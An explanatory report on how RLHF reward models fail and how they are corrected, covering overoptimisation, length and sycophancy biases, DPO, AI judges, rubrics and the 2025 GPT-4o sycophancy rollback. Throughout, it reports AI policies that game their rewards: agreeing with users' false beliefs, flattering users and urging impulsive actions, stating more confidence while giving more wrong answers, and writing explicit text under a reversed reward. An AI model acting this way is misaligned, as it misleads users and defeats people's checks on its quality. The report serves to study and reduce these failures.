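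After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite values. The rate was higher than for the opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. For 20 values chosen at random, the rate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than for the opposite, so the effect came from the content of particular rubrics and not from the use of rubrics itself.

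The experiment also shows that a rubric may help little. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, and rewarding the opposite of traits such as supportiveness and empathy lowered that rate by only one percentage point. None of these rubrics directly rewarded correcting false claims, which might have worked better.

### A penalty that adapts to the prompt

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that applies only where the reward model favours agreement. On prompts that contain a false belief, it subtracts from the score of every agreeing answer the amount

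λ(x) = β · max( 0, log(m₁ / m₀) )

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers to prompt x. If all the agreeing answers scored 0.4 higher than all the correcting ones, the penalty would be 0.4 and would cancel the advantage exactly. If the reward model already favoured correction, the penalty would be zero.

With this penalty, the best policy agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that meet this condition, it is the closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had.

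They did not train a model with the penalty, and it would be hard to apply. It requires identifying which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it, but users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. If an automatic detector makes these judgements, the policy can learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so they suggest using a single average penalty instead. They report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar agreement signal during best-of-n sampling.

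### When one bias replaces another

The simplest correction for length is to subtract points for every token. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

R = r − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

and tried values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ, with four training runs for each. At the highest value, shortening an answer from 200 to 170 tokens earned 2.4 points. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty and with the strongest one.

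| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice scores did not change, so a researcher who checked only those scores and answer length would have judged the correction a success.

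Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a long, careful and correct answer, 2 points to a short, confident and wrong one, and 1 point to a short admission of ignorance. Without a penalty, the correct answer wins. If a length penalty takes 2 points from the correct answer, the confident, wrong one wins instead. The reward model already overvalued confidence, but this didn't change which answer won while length and care earned more points. In the experiment, leaving out qualifications was probably an easy way to save tokens, and reward models tend to score the result as more confident.

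Length and sycophancy may also be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict. Other users had judged each of these people to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In their training experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

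The usual tests miss such shifts because they score a fixed set of answers, while the corrected reward model leads the policy to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by retesting a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across a whole set of test answers, the method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher. On mathematics problems, all five reward models scored longer answers higher, and for one of them the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

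They also prove that a larger or better fixed test would not solve the problem, even if it included the true quality of every answer. The proof uses the same reward model, correction and test set with four different starting models. The test results are identical, but the policies differ after training. The first has improved without picking up a different bias, the second has improved but picked one up, the third has picked one up without improving, and the fourth has become worse.

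A survey covered 30 published works on correcting labeller biases in reward models. In five, true quality fell in at least some settings, and none of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. The survey recommends applying the corrected reward model to at least two starting models, through best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new outputs.

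## What goes wrong when a reward model stands in for people?

A reward model turns tens of thousands of human judgements into scores for millions of outputs. The scores are most reliable for text similar to what labellers compared, but training the policy for higher scores moves its outputs away from that text. This mismatch between the reward model's training data and the outputs it scores is called distribution shift. If training goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while people's approval of the outputs stalls and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

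### Reward model error and labeller bias

Reward model error is the gap between what labellers would choose and what the reward model predicts, so it is a separate problem from labeller bias. A reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly would still give copied summaries higher scores if labellers preferred them.

Labeller bias and reward model error may both have affected how the 2020 summarisation project treated length. People preferred improved summaries less often when the edit had shortened them, perhaps because they liked longer summaries. But the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the shortened versions only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people, so it had added a bias towards length beyond any that people had.

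Gao, Schulman and Hilton draw the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people judging it had approved of the appearance, so a more accurate reward model would have rewarded it too.

### Training on old labels

Christiano and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. They used simulated comparisons, so labellers' mistakes cannot explain the results.

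Training on these old comparisons worked poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, probably because an untrained player loses most points, so the early clips contained few examples of winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback as the policy learns.

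Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison with human labels. For each task, they trained one policy with online collection and another on the same number of labels collected offline.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Labellers preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
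| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

(The introduction to the paper gives 71% for Reddit summaries, but its table of results gives 64%.)

Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks, even though the policies had moved far from the starting model. For cheerfulness, the researchers set a target KL divergence of 10 nats, at which a typical output is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Distance from the starting model therefore isn't enough to make a reward model fail. A rule such as "happier is better" may still hold for text far from the training data, but a rule for judging the starting model's mostly inaccurate summaries may not work on better ones.

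The evidence on summaries is less certain than it looks, because each percentage compares only two training runs. On news, the online policy also had the higher average ROUGE score, 28.7 against 25.6, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be largely noise. Their three online news policies, trained on different numbers of labels, differed by up to 2.6 points with no steady trend. On Reddit, the online and offline policies differed by only 0.1 points.

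The labellers who preferred the online policies came from the same company as the labellers whose judgements were used to train them. Online collection gave the reward model many more copied summaries to learn from, so it could have learned labellers' taste for copying more accurately, which may partly explain why they preferred the online summaries. The preference probably also reflects real quality, since the researchers found that the offline Reddit policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

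### Why fresh labels were harder to check

In the online system, training could not pass episode n until labellers had supplied

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final number and T is the total of two million episodes. Halfway through training, three-quarters of the labels still needed at the start had to be in. This schedule concentrated labelling early, when the policy was changing from its starting point, but it also left Scale AI little time to check the work.

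The quality checks also suffered from distribution shift. Scale tested freelancers with questions that all used the starting model's outputs, which at first looked just like the real work. As the policy changed, freelancers could have learned to recognise the test questions and taken care only on those, though the paper does not report that anyone did. The tests were also a poor check on how freelancers judged copied summaries, because the starting model seldom copied whole sentences.

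Label quality sometimes dropped for long periods, and the researchers often discovered this only after a training run had ended. Online collection reduced errors from the reward model's unfamiliarity with new outputs, but it made labeller bias harder to catch. Ziegler and colleagues never tested offline collection with slow, careful checking. They had expected to need online labels, so they required the same fast turnaround for their offline experiments.

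Collecting labels in batches was a compromise that let the researchers check each batch thoroughly before using it. Ziegler and colleagues also planned to refit the reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far, and Stiennon and colleagues retrained on the accumulated data the following year. Within each round, however, the policy trains against a frozen reward model, so researchers need to know how far they can safely optimise the policy against it.

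### When approval starts to fall

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the weight of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement while labellers' approval fell, and eventually people preferred the summaries it scored lower.

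When the researchers optimised ROUGE with best-of-n sampling, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the preference-trained policies. The reward models still matched labellers' preferences 62% of the time on those pairs.

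Measuring such curves with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold one.

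They described the results with two formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in the gold score is

best-of-n sampling: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and, in general, differ between the two methods. The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly the improvement fades. The second formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

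The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400. Raising n to 60,000 reduces the gain only to 1.16, and eliminating it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy step by step, so it has no such practical limit.

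Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could train against them for longer. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given divergence, so the effect was like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

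The gold reward model was an imperfect substitute for people. It had the same kind of architecture as the models trained to imitate it, so they may have shared some mistakes that people would have noticed. But Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, so the general shape is credible even if the exact formulas do not hold for people.

### Why scores and quality separate

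Gao and colleagues use a classification of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two of these mechanisms seem to explain most of their results.

The first is random error in the scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, and selecting high scores selects for both. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings on average

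Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of real quality. With an error variance half as large as the variance in quality, that is 0.67 points. Real quality still rises with the score in this case, so random error of this kind cannot explain why it eventually falls.

Distribution shift can make a reward model unreliable. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any that labellers saw. Gao and colleagues had observed such answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup. They think distribution shift accounts for most of the decline in their curves.

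### How much new labels help

More comparisons produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do much better than that, although Gao and colleagues note that this conflicted with other results inside OpenAI. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially.

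More data also allows the policy to move further, but only slightly. Aouad and colleagues derived a logarithmic rule under which quadrupling the number of comparisons allows about 1.4 more nats of KL divergence. In their experiments, they found the best stopping point by checking true scores at each value of n. A project that relies on human judgements would have to pay for new ones to do the same.

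Collecting labels in rounds should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add

b · d · log k

to the gain from reinforcement learning. Moving from two rounds to four would therefore add as much as moving from one to two. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested.

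Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter reward model provided the preference labels by comparing the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models trained on those labels had 70 million.

In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats, ending below its starting level. By the fourth round, the score stayed above that level even at high divergence. This was true even when the researchers trained each reward model on only the latest comparisons, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data did not increase. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds, as Ziegler and colleagues had planned to do, worked best, though it also gave the reward model more data. Improvement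 slowed after about three rounds, roughly as expected from the logarithm, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original supervised model and trained it against the newest reward model. When they continued from the previous policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average true score never rose above the starting level in the third and fourth rounds. By then its outputs had become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer options to reward.

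None of these simulations included labeller bias, because the simulated labeller's choices were correct by definition. With real labellers, extra rounds would correct the reward model's mistakes about what people choose, but they would also give it more examples of any habit those people shared.

Another approach is to update the reward model continuously. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a broader move in this direction and proposes adjusting the reward model at every training step, using groups of responses from the current policy. The adjustment is self-supervised, so it can adapt the reward model to new outputs but adds no new information about whether people like them.

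Some rewards do stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a language model judge so that its stated probability of an answer being correct matched how often such answers were correct. It then used that probability as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and checked all 25,600 of the model's answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. But the run was short, and the tasks, unlike summarization, had definite answers.

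### Accurate scores that barely differ

A policy can also learn slowly from an accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on which of two outputs scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. REINFORCE changes an output's probability in proportion to r − b, its score minus the average score. If the policy's likely outputs all score almost the same, r − b is close to zero for each and the policy hardly changes.

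Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, meaning the average squared difference between an output's score and the mean score, taken over the policy's own outputs for a prompt. With other conditions held equal, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to

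variance^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so training that starts slowly cannot speed up straight away.

The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. They trained five of the models on comparisons of the initial policy's own outputs and data from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, mixed in different proportions. Another reward model served as the true reward and supplied all the labels. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table includes three of the five mixtures.

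| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, the policy improved faster with one of the trained reward models than with the true reward. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the trained models, and in some cases it could fall. High reward variance speeds up early training, but whether the policy keeps improving on the true reward depends on the reward model's accuracy.

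After one pass, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance, so the proof is stronger evidence than the exact figures.

The table also shows the problem with using old or unrelated comparisons. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the three on that dataset but the least accurate on outputs from the policy it had to train. Razin and colleagues found that such models worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation. In a further test with public reward models, the best choice varied from one policy to another, so no single accuracy score could identify it. Variance matters less for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of outputs, so a perfectly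 accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

### One network for two jobs

To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, Ziegler and colleagues also tried combining the two in a single network. Both start as copies of the same language model, so one network could in principle produce text through one final layer and scores through another. The researchers hoped that training the policy would also improve the reward model, keeping it strong enough to resist exploitation, and that sharing computation would save time.

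Several attempts to use one network for both the reward model and the policy failed because the two had very different amounts of training data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy had two million episodes, or about 33 per label. To keep the scores accurate throughout policy training, the network would have had to go through the labels many times, and it would then have memorised them instead of learning a general rule. With separate networks, the researchers could go through the labels just once each time they fitted the reward model.

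Stiennon and colleagues also separated the policy from PPO's value network, which predicts how much reward an output will receive while the policy is still generating it. They gave the value network its own parameters because updating shared ones could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

### A reversed sign

During the 2019 project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy still had a reason to write natural language. In effect, it was maximising

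−r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The best policy for this reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(−r/β), so it favours fluent text with the lowest possible scores.

The task was to continue stories cheerfully, and the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The reward model had accurately learned what labellers disliked most, but the training algorithm used its scores in reverse, so the policy was rewarded for the continuations it should have avoided.

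The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the "Andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller who saw something badly wrong could halt training.

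## Is a separate reward model still needed?

Ziegler and colleagues fitted a reward model because labellers could judge only tens of thousands of summaries, while training needed scores for two million. Researchers have since found other ways to deal with this shortage of labels. They can train the policy directly on the comparisons, so that no new output needs a score, or they can get scores from a general-purpose language model, a written rubric or a program that checks answers. Companies with public chatbots can also collect ratings from their users.

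### Training on the comparisons themselves

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward network. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, written here with the rescaling term Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, so it is too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

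r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. If c is the chosen output, d the rejected one and σ the logistic function, the loss for one comparison becomes

loss = −log σ( β log( π(c|x) / ρ(c|x) ) − β log( π(d|x) / ρ(d|x) ) )

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the score replaced by β log(π/ρ), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen summary and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the predicted chance of the labeller's choice has risen from 50% to 53%. Each update widens the gap further, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

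DPO offers no protection against labeller bias. In the earlier example, with a 60% preference for copied summaries and a β of 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when the odds of copying have risen 58-fold. Fully successful reinforcement learning against a reward model would produce the same rise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that DPO depends on the quality and coverage of its comparisons and may inherit their biases.

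Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO using the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained with a reward model and PPO. When people compared the two policies' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's best win rate against the reference summaries was 36%, compared with 26% for PPO. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

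### Fresh outputs

Because DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, it has the same weakness as offline collection. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports a test on Reddit summaries. One policy trained for five passes on the same pairs of summaries from the starting model. Another trained for five rounds, each time on two new summaries it had written of each post. In both cases, the preferred summary in each pair was chosen using reward scores. The first policy stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass, while the second improved substantially. The second also trained on five times as many distinct pairs, so some of its advantage may come from variety.

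Labelling fresh outputs by hand would bring back the cost that DPO was meant to avoid, but a reward model fitted to the original comparisons can label them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tried this with summaries. They trained a policy with DPO, then fitted a separate reward model to the same comparisons. The policy wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO again on the best and worst of each set. The policy improved without new human judgements.

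This is surprising, because a reward model cannot add any information about labellers' preferences that is missing from their comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In their experiments, both routes used the same starting model, data and optimiser. To explain the difference, they tried nearly tripling the number of prompts. This barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. The reward model also improved the DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so the improvement did not depend on unusually varied data.

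They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a good judge is easier to learn from limited data. As evidence, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries in best-of-n sampling almost as well as reward models as large as the policy. They do not claim to have ruled out every other cause.

### How much each comparison teaches

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, that DPO may need more labels than training a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished text, while a DPO policy has to set the probability of each token, which depends on how good every possible continuation would be. Even if labellers respond to only a few features of a text, the policy's target may involve many more.

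They prove this for a simple task with outputs two tokens long. If a text has d features, only k of them affect the reward, and there are n comparisons, then the errors shrink in proportion to

DPO: d / n

separate reward model: k · log(d) / n

With 1,000 features, 50 of which matter, the reward model would need about a third as many comparisons, ignoring constants that the formulas omit. This assumes a fitting method that limits how many features the reward model can use, which ordinary training does not do. A method that is easier to compute has a weaker guarantee. However, in an experiment with GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models also outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

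The advantage of a separate reward model depends on how good that model is. When Shi and colleagues trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted, a version of DPO that used fresh outputs did better than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when they gave it an accurate reward and froze half of the policy's layers.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on the same data, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind ranked new pairs correctly.

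| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

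The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. To raise an answer's implicit reward, training must make its words more probable, which makes other words in the same positions less probable. A paraphrase uses some of those other words, so its reward can fall. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained models to favour a few sentences expressing agreement over a few expressing disagreement. On paraphrases of these sentences, separate reward models were always right, while implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that a separate preference model judged a policy's newly generated outputs more accurately than the implicit reward did.

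Razin and colleagues found that having to learn to write does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. They trained models to recognise a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward recognised them 99.3% of the time, although the same model could not produce a single correct one. They accept that having to learn to write may still affect the quality of the trained policies. A separate reward model is also not always more accurate on unfamiliar text. The table shows one clear exception, the move from chat to mathematics and code, where the implicit reward did better.

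### AI judges in place of labellers

Replacing human labellers with a language model saves more money than removing the reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 language model to compare pairs of outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model received instructions, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a probability that the first or second output was better. The order of the outputs could affect the result, especially with smaller models, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated that these labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

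Researchers fitted one reward model to AI labels and another to human labels, trained a policy against each, and had people evaluate the outputs.

| Human evaluation | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

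In direct comparisons of their summaries, each policy won half the time, so the AI labels were good enough to produce outputs that people liked equally well. The labels could still have been biased, because a preference that the judge and the evaluators shared would have helped both policies. Both policies wrote longer outputs than the supervised model, but they still beat it after the researchers adjusted for length.

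A judge that takes little compute can also score every output during training. Lee and colleagues tried this by prompting a small version of PaLM 2 to mark each output from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of taking the most likely mark, so an output could score 7.3 or 7.6. Such scores avoid a problem that Ziegler and colleagues had with human labellers, whose marks bunched at 7 and 8. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on these scores to the supervised model's 74% of the time. They preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge's comparisons.

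A machine judge can reward the policy's outputs directly, taking the person's place in direct human reward. This avoids the errors that come from fitting a reward model to the starting policy's outputs, because the judge was never trained on them. The policy can still exploit the judge's own mistakes.

### Agreement with people

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on three pairs of summarisation policies. When one policy was much better, GPT-4 agreed with people about 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 87% of the time. The comparison between DPO and PPO was closer, and which one GPT-4 picked as the winner depended on the wording of its instructions.

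| Judge | DPO's share of wins over PPO | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary was better | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4, also asked which was more concise | 54% | 67% |
| People | 58% | 65% |

With the first wording, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more often than they agreed with each other, but it picked the wrong policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that it preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge, like a labeller, is unbiased. Some judges also have biases that labellers lack, such as the strong preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

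Questions with known answers allow a stricter test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. Averaged over five kinds of task, the best reward model chose the correct response 69% of the time and the best judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, did so 68% of the time. With a different prompt, the same version of Claude scored 59%. With the better prompt, Claude had the highest score on mathematics, 86%, but it scored only 54% on programming, where an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 74%. These models are now old, and current judges are probably much more accurate. Sensitivity to the prompt's wording is the more lasting problem, because developers have to choose a prompt before they know which one matches people's judgements.

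Lambert writes that many developers now use AI judges instead of reward models to create preference data, although judges tend to score lower than reward models on tests designed for reward models.

### Written rubrics

Instead of asking a judge which output is better, developers can ask it to score many specific qualities. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, such as whether a response overstates its certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments. A language model scored each response on each item, and the reward was a weighted sum,

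R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

where s is the score on an item and w its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had the same language model rank responses with the constitution as its guide, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings. This is still a reward model fitted to preferences, but no person made the comparisons, and anyone can read what it rewards.

A developer can change one of these priorities by changing its weight, whereas the same change with preference data would usually require new judgements. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, then fine-tuned three models on the highest-scoring responses. The models moved towards conservative positions, including on topics not in the training data. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made responses both more helpful and more harmful, so a rubric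 makes such conflicts visible but does not resolve them.

The readable items also limit which biases the reward can learn. When the researchers trained on labels with a deliberate gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced it, but the rubric passed on much less of it. Some items are hard to judge from one response. To score sycophancy, for example, the judge compared the response with new ones written without the user's opinion in the prompt. These comparisons take extra computation, and the approach relies on a language model to apply every item correctly.

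### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can decide whether an output is right. It can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, or run tests on code. Such a reward has no labeller bias and does not become less accurate as the policy changes, provided the tests cover what matters.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training methods on school mathematics problems with checkable answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts reached 58.0% accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning reached 54.4% and basic DPO 49.8%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. The paper suggests that the larger model produced enough correct solutions for its attempts to be useful training data.

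After training on mathematics, the methods' results differed by 19.3 percentage points on the mathematics test, but by less than half a point on average across three tests of general reasoning. None of the methods meaningfully changed the model's original scores on those three tests. This was a small model trained on one narrow dataset, so gains from larger and more varied training may carry over better.

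Developers may still want a trained reward model for checkable tasks, because answer keys exist only for problems someone has already solved. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions marked right or wrong to predict whether a new solution is correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Developers can use both kinds to choose among a system's answers to a new problem, and can train them without asking people to compare outputs.

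No program can check whether a summary includes the points that matter to a reader. A program can count copied sentences or confirm that names and figures appear in the source, but a policy rewarded for passing those checks might copy the source's first three sentences, as the 2019 summariser nearly did.

### Ratings from users

A popular chatbot could collect far more human judgements than the early laboratories could. If a service wrote 100 million replies a day and users rated one in a thousand, it would collect 100,000 ratings a day, more than Ziegler and colleagues gathered for any policy. But the other 99.9% of replies would have no rating, and neither would new outputs generated during training. The company would still need a reward model to predict ratings for these from the ones it had collected.

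On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding user ratings to its training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The programmer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

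A small addition to the reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest correction 0.2 points more than a flattering reply, and the new signal gives the flattering reply 0.3 points more than the correction. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the primary reward alone multiplies the odds of the correction over flattery by exp(2), or about 7.4. Once the new signal is added, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 points, and the best policy instead multiplies the odds of flattery over the correction by about 2.7, even though the primary reward is unchanged.

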